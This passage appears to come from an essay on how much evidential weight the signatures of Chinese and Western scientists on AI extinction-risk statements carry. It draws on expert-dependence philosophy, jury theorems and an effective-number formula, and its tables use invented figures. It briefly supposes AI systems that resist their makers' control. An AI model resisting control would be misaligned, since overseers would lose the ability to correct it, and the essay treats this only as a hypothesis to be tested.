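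National interests differ even more. Ahmed told Overthink that the AI safety community shares Washington's fear of China, and that its members say it would at least be better for a dangerous AI to come from the United States. She may be right about many Americans in the field, but fear of China can't have been why Chinese scientists joined. They do have a national interest in taking part, because the dialogues give China a say in rules that Americans might otherwise write. That could explain why Beijing tolerates or even welcomes the meetings, but it doesn't explain well why anyone would say that AI might eliminate humanity, since a milder statement about cooperation would have served the same purpose.

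### Which features could explain the fear

A feature that all the signatories share may have nothing to do with their fear. All eight can read English, for example, but nobody thinks that reading English causes fear of AI. A feature that explains the fear should be less common among similar people who aren't afraid.

Grace and colleagues found that industry researchers were no more worried about extinction than academics, and that people with first degrees from Asia were no less worried than the rest. This is evidence against attributing the concern to company ties or a Western education. However, the survey didn't ask where people took their doctorates, so it can't rule out that graduate school in America influenced the views of Yao, Zhang and Xue.

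Yann LeCun has the same profession as Hinton and Bengio and much the same wealth and rank, but he has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young man, and spent more than a decade at Meta. One person proves little, and a critic could say that Meta gave him a reason to be dismissive. But in that case, working for a technology company can push a scientist towards either view, so it doesn't explain why so many are afraid.

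LeCun also thinks that today's language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, whereas Hinton and Bengio expect AI to surpass people fairly soon. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar link between expecting artificial general intelligence and worrying about existential risk. A technical career may encourage that expectation, either because specialists understand the technology or because people tend to overrate whatever they have spent their lives on. Of the features listed, a technical career is the most likely to explain some of the fear, but it is also the main reason for consulting these people.

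Experts often gain access to governments after they start to fear AI catastrophe. Governments asked Bengio to chair the international report after he became known for his warnings. The role might make it awkward for him to change his mind, but it can't be why he first became worried.

Distance from present harms is harder to rule out as an explanation. LeCun is also distant from them, so this doesn't explain why he and Hinton disagree. But it could still explain why experts as a group talk more about extinction than other people would in their place. Testing that would require asking people without that distance, such as the badly paid workers who label data for AI companies. Ahmed told Hendrix that some of these workers believe the industry's grand story of technological progress even though they are unlikely to benefit from it. If many of them also feared extinction, distance from present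 harms would be a poor explanation of the fear.

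## How much weight a list of connected signatories carries

When scientists have similar careers, attend the same meetings and read the same books, their agreement about AI is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers, because whatever misled one of them could have misled the others too. They may still all be right. Philosophers have worked out when an extra believer adds no evidence, and statisticians have a formula for how much weight a connected group should carry.

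### Followers and critics

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a non-expert should choose between experts who disagree, and whether siding with the larger group makes sense. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that asking a thousand followers is no better than asking the guru.

Goldman's argument uses odds, as in the earlier example of an expert whose warning triples the odds of a danger. If a second expert agrees, the listener should multiply the odds again, by the chance that the second would agree with the first if the danger were real, divided by the chance of agreement if it were not. A follower who repeats the first expert 80 per cent of the time in either case, whom Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector", gives a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Someone who would agree 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real, but only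 40 per cent of the time if it were not, doubles the odds.

The second expert can add support by reaching the conclusion separately, for example through their own experiment. They can also do so after hearing the first expert's reasons, if they look hard for objections and find that the objections fail. Goldman thinks outsiders can often presume that scientists have done some of this, because scientists criticise one another. But he also thinks a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on each other. For example, he would not advise anyone to adopt creationism even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

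In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) rejected Goldman's principle and gave a qualified defence of going by the numbers. Alves and Posselt explain his objection with a weather forecast in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. People who repeat a forecaster's predictions may be hopeless at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, in which case their trust is evidence that the forecast is right. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, found the argument persuasive for climate change, because even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues, they would know which ones to rely on.

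In a related objection in 2013, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey pointed out that people can depend on a source without being blind to its faults, since they can check how reliable it is and watch for contrary evidence. Barnett replies in *Belief Dependence* with an example about students taking a logic exam. Chad copies Beth's answer, and an onlooker wants to know how much weight to give Chad's agreement.

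Suppose that Beth answers five out of six questions correctly, and that the onlooker starts with no idea of the answer. Beth's answer alone makes the odds 5 to 1 that it is right. If Chad copies blindly, the odds stay at 5 to 1. If he checks what he copies, catches half of Beth's mistakes and never changes a correct answer, his agreement raises the odds to 10 to 1. If he is as good as Beth and works alone, his agreement raises them to 25 to 1. Agreement from someone who checks what he copies is therefore some evidence, but much weaker than agreement from someone who works independently.

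By Barnett's test, a second opinion is completely dependent on a first if someone who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty. This test also deals with much of Coady's objection. If Chad looked into Beth's record before copying her answer, his trust in her is evidence for that answer. But an onlooker who already knows that Chad trusts Beth learns nothing more from seeing her answer on his paper.

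If a Chinese professor signed a statement only because he trusts Hinton and Bengio, his signature would add very little, even if Coady is right, because he would be vouching for two people whose competence is already well known. A professor who looked for flaws in the argument and might have refused to sign would add more. Readers can't tell from a list which kind of professor signed, so what the scientists have written and said at home is better evidence than their names. Zhang Bo, for instance, drew on his own field when he complained that neural networks are fragile and opaque.

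### Sharing evidence without copying

People who have never met can also make the same mistake. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, and one person, Dawn, who judges by its head movements. Both methods work 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. The millions say that a certain chicken is male and Dawn says that it is female. An onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because each rests on a single, equally reliable test.

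Experts sometimes misapply their methods, so it helps somewhat to have a second person use the same method. If twenty computer scientists study the argument that flawed training could produce a system that resists its makers, they will probably catch any slip in the reasoning that only one of them would make. They are much less likely to catch a false assumption that everyone in computer science shares. Experts who share evidence still have some protection against the first kind of mistake, but those who copy a conclusion have no protection against either.

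The same distinction matters for the most famous argument for large groups. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 85 per cent of the time in a group of 25 and about 98 per cent in a group of 101.

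The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why this result is too optimistic. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but they may still have heard the same misleading witness or learned the same concepts. Some mathematicians have modelled such links by assuming that each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability, and others by assuming a correlation between each pair of votes.

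A later version of the theorem allows for misleading evidence. Larger groups still do better, but even a very large one is only about as reliable as the evidence its members share. If that evidence points the wrong way in one case out of five and the right way in the rest, a majority of millions will still be wrong in one case out of five. Nobody has seen a superintelligent system, so much of the case that AI could cause extinction rests on theory and on experiments with weaker models. If these are misleading, they probably mislead people in China and the United States alike.

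A whole field can also share a bias. Goldman describes two ways this might happen, and both resemble the privilege charge. A field that leaves out certain kinds of people may miss or undervalue some of the evidence, and a field that competes for money may exaggerate its findings to outsiders. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. Agreement among ten company-sponsored reports should therefore carry little weight. AI researchers in industry and academia showed no comparable gap in 2023, when both groups gave the same median probability of extinction, but that comparison could not detect a bias common to both.

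### Twenty signatories worth two

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of connected sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Statisticians therefore describe a list of connected signatories by its effective number, which is how many independent signatories would provide the same information.

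The simplest case has n experts who each estimate some quantity. Their errors have the same typical size, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance (the average squared error) of the group's average is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of one expert. For independent experts it would be 1 divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives:

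**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

Here r measures how strongly the experts' errors are correlated, not how often the experts agree. Two accurate thermometers nearly always agree because both are right, but that agreement doesn't mean their errors are correlated.

The inputs in the table are invented. Within each group, r is 0.5.

| Signatories | Correlation between the groups | Effective number |
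|---|---|---|
| 20 from one group | – | 1.90 |
| 40 from one group | – | 1.95 |
| 20, plus 5 from a separate group | 0 | 3.57 |
| 20, plus 5 with some links to the first group | 0.25 | 2.48 |
| 20, plus 5 as connected to the first group as its own members are | 0.5 | 1.92 |

Doubling the first group from 20 to 40 adds only 0.05 of an independent judgment. When r is 0.5, half of the variance in each person's error comes from something that affects everyone. Averaging more people's judgments shrinks the other half but leaves the shared half unchanged, so the effective number of independent judgments can't rise above 1 divided by r, which is 2.

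Five genuine outsiders add 1.67 to the effective number, over thirty times as much as 20 more insiders would. A reader gets the full benefit only by giving the two groups nearly equal weight. Weighting each of the 25 people equally gives an effective number of only 2.78, because the 20 insiders dominate the average. If the five newcomers share the insiders' errors, they add just 0.02.

Whether a signatory counts as an outsider depends on what might have caused the mistake. A scientist who grew up and trained in China may count as one if the suspected cause is Western culture. But if the suspected cause is a comfortable distance from the harms AI does now, a professor in Beijing is an insider, and a badly paid data labeller would be a much better addition to the list.

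Even weak connections between signatories greatly reduce the evidence a long list provides. The 2024 copy of the extinction statement has about 690 names, nine of them with posts in mainland China. If r were only 0.1 between every two signatories, the other 681 would count as 9.9 independent judgments. If the nine were independent of the rest but had the same correlation among themselves, they would add another 5, so about 1 per cent of the names would provide a third of the list's evidence. If the nine were instead as correlated with the rest as the rest are with each other, they would add about 0.002 of a judgment.

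The reply that experts elsewhere also worry is therefore stronger than the small Chinese share of that list first suggests, provided the nine are fairly independent. Their independence is doubtful, because the best-known Chinese signatories include people with American doctorates and long-standing Western colleagues. The list's true weight probably lies between the two extremes, but nobody knows where.

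Other research supports the general pattern. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) write in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that, under Clemen and Winkler's formula, an extra expert whose opinions correlate with the others' usually adds very little. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) reports that the gains from averaging professional forecasters' predictions diminish sharply as the number of forecasters grows.

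Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model why experts' opinions correlate. In their model, the correlation depends on how many clues are available, how closely the clues are related, how the experts weigh them, and how consistent the experts are. Two experts who rely on the same few clues can therefore have highly correlated opinions without speaking to each other.

The formula can't calculate how much weight any actual statement on AI should carry. Researchers can estimate r for economic forecasters by comparing their past forecasts with what happened, but there is no record of past extinctions to compare with the signatories' views. A signature also records agreement rather than a numerical estimate, and some pairs of signatories are much more closely connected than others. But the formula still shows that the number of names matters far less than how the people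 are connected.

### One per cent of a large field

A list can be unrepresentative even if every signatory reached their view independently. If 1 per cent of a field of 100,000 people hold a view and all of them sign, the list has 1,000 names. If half the field holds the view and one in fifty of those people signs, the list is the same length. A random survey of 100 people would easily distinguish the two cases, since about one person would hold the view in the first and about 50 in the second.

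A field of that size is realistic, as the team at University College London invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to its survey. Organisers who search for supporters, as the IDAIS organisers did, can fill a list from an even smaller minority. This is harder when the signatories must be eminent, because there are fewer people to choose from. Finding 25 worried people among 10,000 Chinese researchers would show almost nothing about the rest, but finding 25 among the 100 most senior would mean that at least a quarter of that group was worried. The Chinese signatories include some very senior people, but also junior colleagues and former officials, so neither example fits them well.

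The Oregon Petition on climate change shows how misleading a long list can be. The Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine began circulating it in 1998. The petition denied that there was convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic heating, and more than 31,000 Americans with degrees in science or related subjects eventually signed it, over 9,000 of them with doctorates. But anyone with a bachelor's degree in an eligible subject could sign, and more than ten million Americans had one, so only about 0.3 per cent of those eligible did. By the organisers' count, 39 of the signatories were climatologists. Surveys of climate scientists found that a large majority thought people were warming the planet.

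The 2023 extinction statement has far fewer signatories than the Oregon Petition, but many more of them work in the relevant field. More importantly, surveys of climate scientists mostly contradicted the Oregon Petition, while surveys of AI researchers did not contradict the extinction statement so clearly. Many of the AI researchers thought an extremely bad outcome possible, though few named extinction as their greatest worry. The extinction statement therefore holds up better than the petition, but only because of the surveys.

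Project Steve began as a joke about such lists. The Discovery Institute, which promotes the idea that an intelligent designer shaped life, had been collecting the names of scientists who doubted Darwin's theory. In 2003 the National Center for Science Education, an American group that defends the teaching of evolution, responded with a statement supporting evolution that only scientists called Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie or Stefan, could sign. The name honoured the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. More than 1,400 scientists have signed.

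The joke also works as a statistical estimate. About 1 per cent of Americans have one of these names, and a name has nothing to do with a person's view of evolution. The 1,400 Steves therefore suggest that roughly 140,000 scientists would have signed if the list had been open to every name. That figure is rough, because Steves may be more common among scientists than in the whole population. The organisers also did not count the Steves who saw the statement and ignored it, so the list gives a rough minimum for support, not a percentage.

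Organisers could easily run a similar exercise in China by writing to every author named Zhang at a leading AI conference, then publishing how many they had asked, how many had signed and how many had refused. This would be much better evidence of Chinese opinion than a fifth signature from Ya-Qin Zhang.

### What the Chinese signatures add

Chinese signatures should change a reader's mind only to the extent that they are more likely if the concern is well founded than if it reflects privilege. The reader has to estimate both probabilities given that prominent Western scientists had already signed and that organisers were looking for Chinese colleagues to join them.

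If the concern is well founded, some senior Chinese scientists would very probably sign. Political caution might stop them, so 0.9 is a reasonable guess for that probability. The probability that they would sign if the privilege charge is right depends on the version of the charge. The figures are invented, and the last column assumes the reader began with even odds between the two explanations.

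| What supposedly causes the fear | Chance of Chinese signatures if the concern is well founded | Chance if it reflects privilege | Ratio | Chance that it is well founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western culture | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% |
| The interests of AI companies | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Distance from present harms | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% |

A fear that came only from Western culture would be fairly unlikely to appear in Beijing. The table has 0.3 rather than 0.01 because of where several of the signatories trained and what Chinese scientists have read. China also has AI companies, and some of the signatories have worked for them, which reduces the second ratio. The third is 1 because senior Chinese professors are about as safe from biased software as senior American ones.

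Readers can replace these guesses with their own. Someone who thinks that determined organisers could always find a few sympathetic Chinese scientists might raise 0.3 to 0.8. The first ratio would then fall from 3 to about 1.1, and the signatures would hardly matter. Someone who thinks that Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang reached their views largely on their own, and took a risk by helping to start the dialogues, might lower 0.3 to 0.1, which would raise the ratio to 9.

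Multiplying the ratio again for each new statement overstates the evidence when the same people keep signing. Four documents with a ratio of 3 each would multiply the odds by 81 if different, unconnected people had signed them. But Ya-Qin Zhang signed all four of the open letters and papers counted earlier, and Yao signed three. Someone who has signed one warning is likely to sign another whether or not the concern is well founded, so the second signature has a ratio close to 1.

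The table also leaves out a third possibility, that scientists everywhere have accepted the same argument without noticing its flaw, for reasons that have nothing to do with wealth or nationality. Chinese signatures would then be just as likely as if the concern were well founded.

Suppose a reader starts by giving each of the three explanations a one-in-three chance, and takes Western culture as the form of privilege. With the same invented figures, the Chinese signatures lower the chance that privilege explains the concern from 33 to 14 per cent. The chance that the concern is well founded rises only from 33 to 43 per cent, and the chance of a shared mistake rises by the same amount. Researchers can't tell these two explanations apart by collecting more signatures from people who accept the same argument. They would have to test the argument itself, for example by checking whether AI systems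 resist control in the way the Shanghai signatories described.
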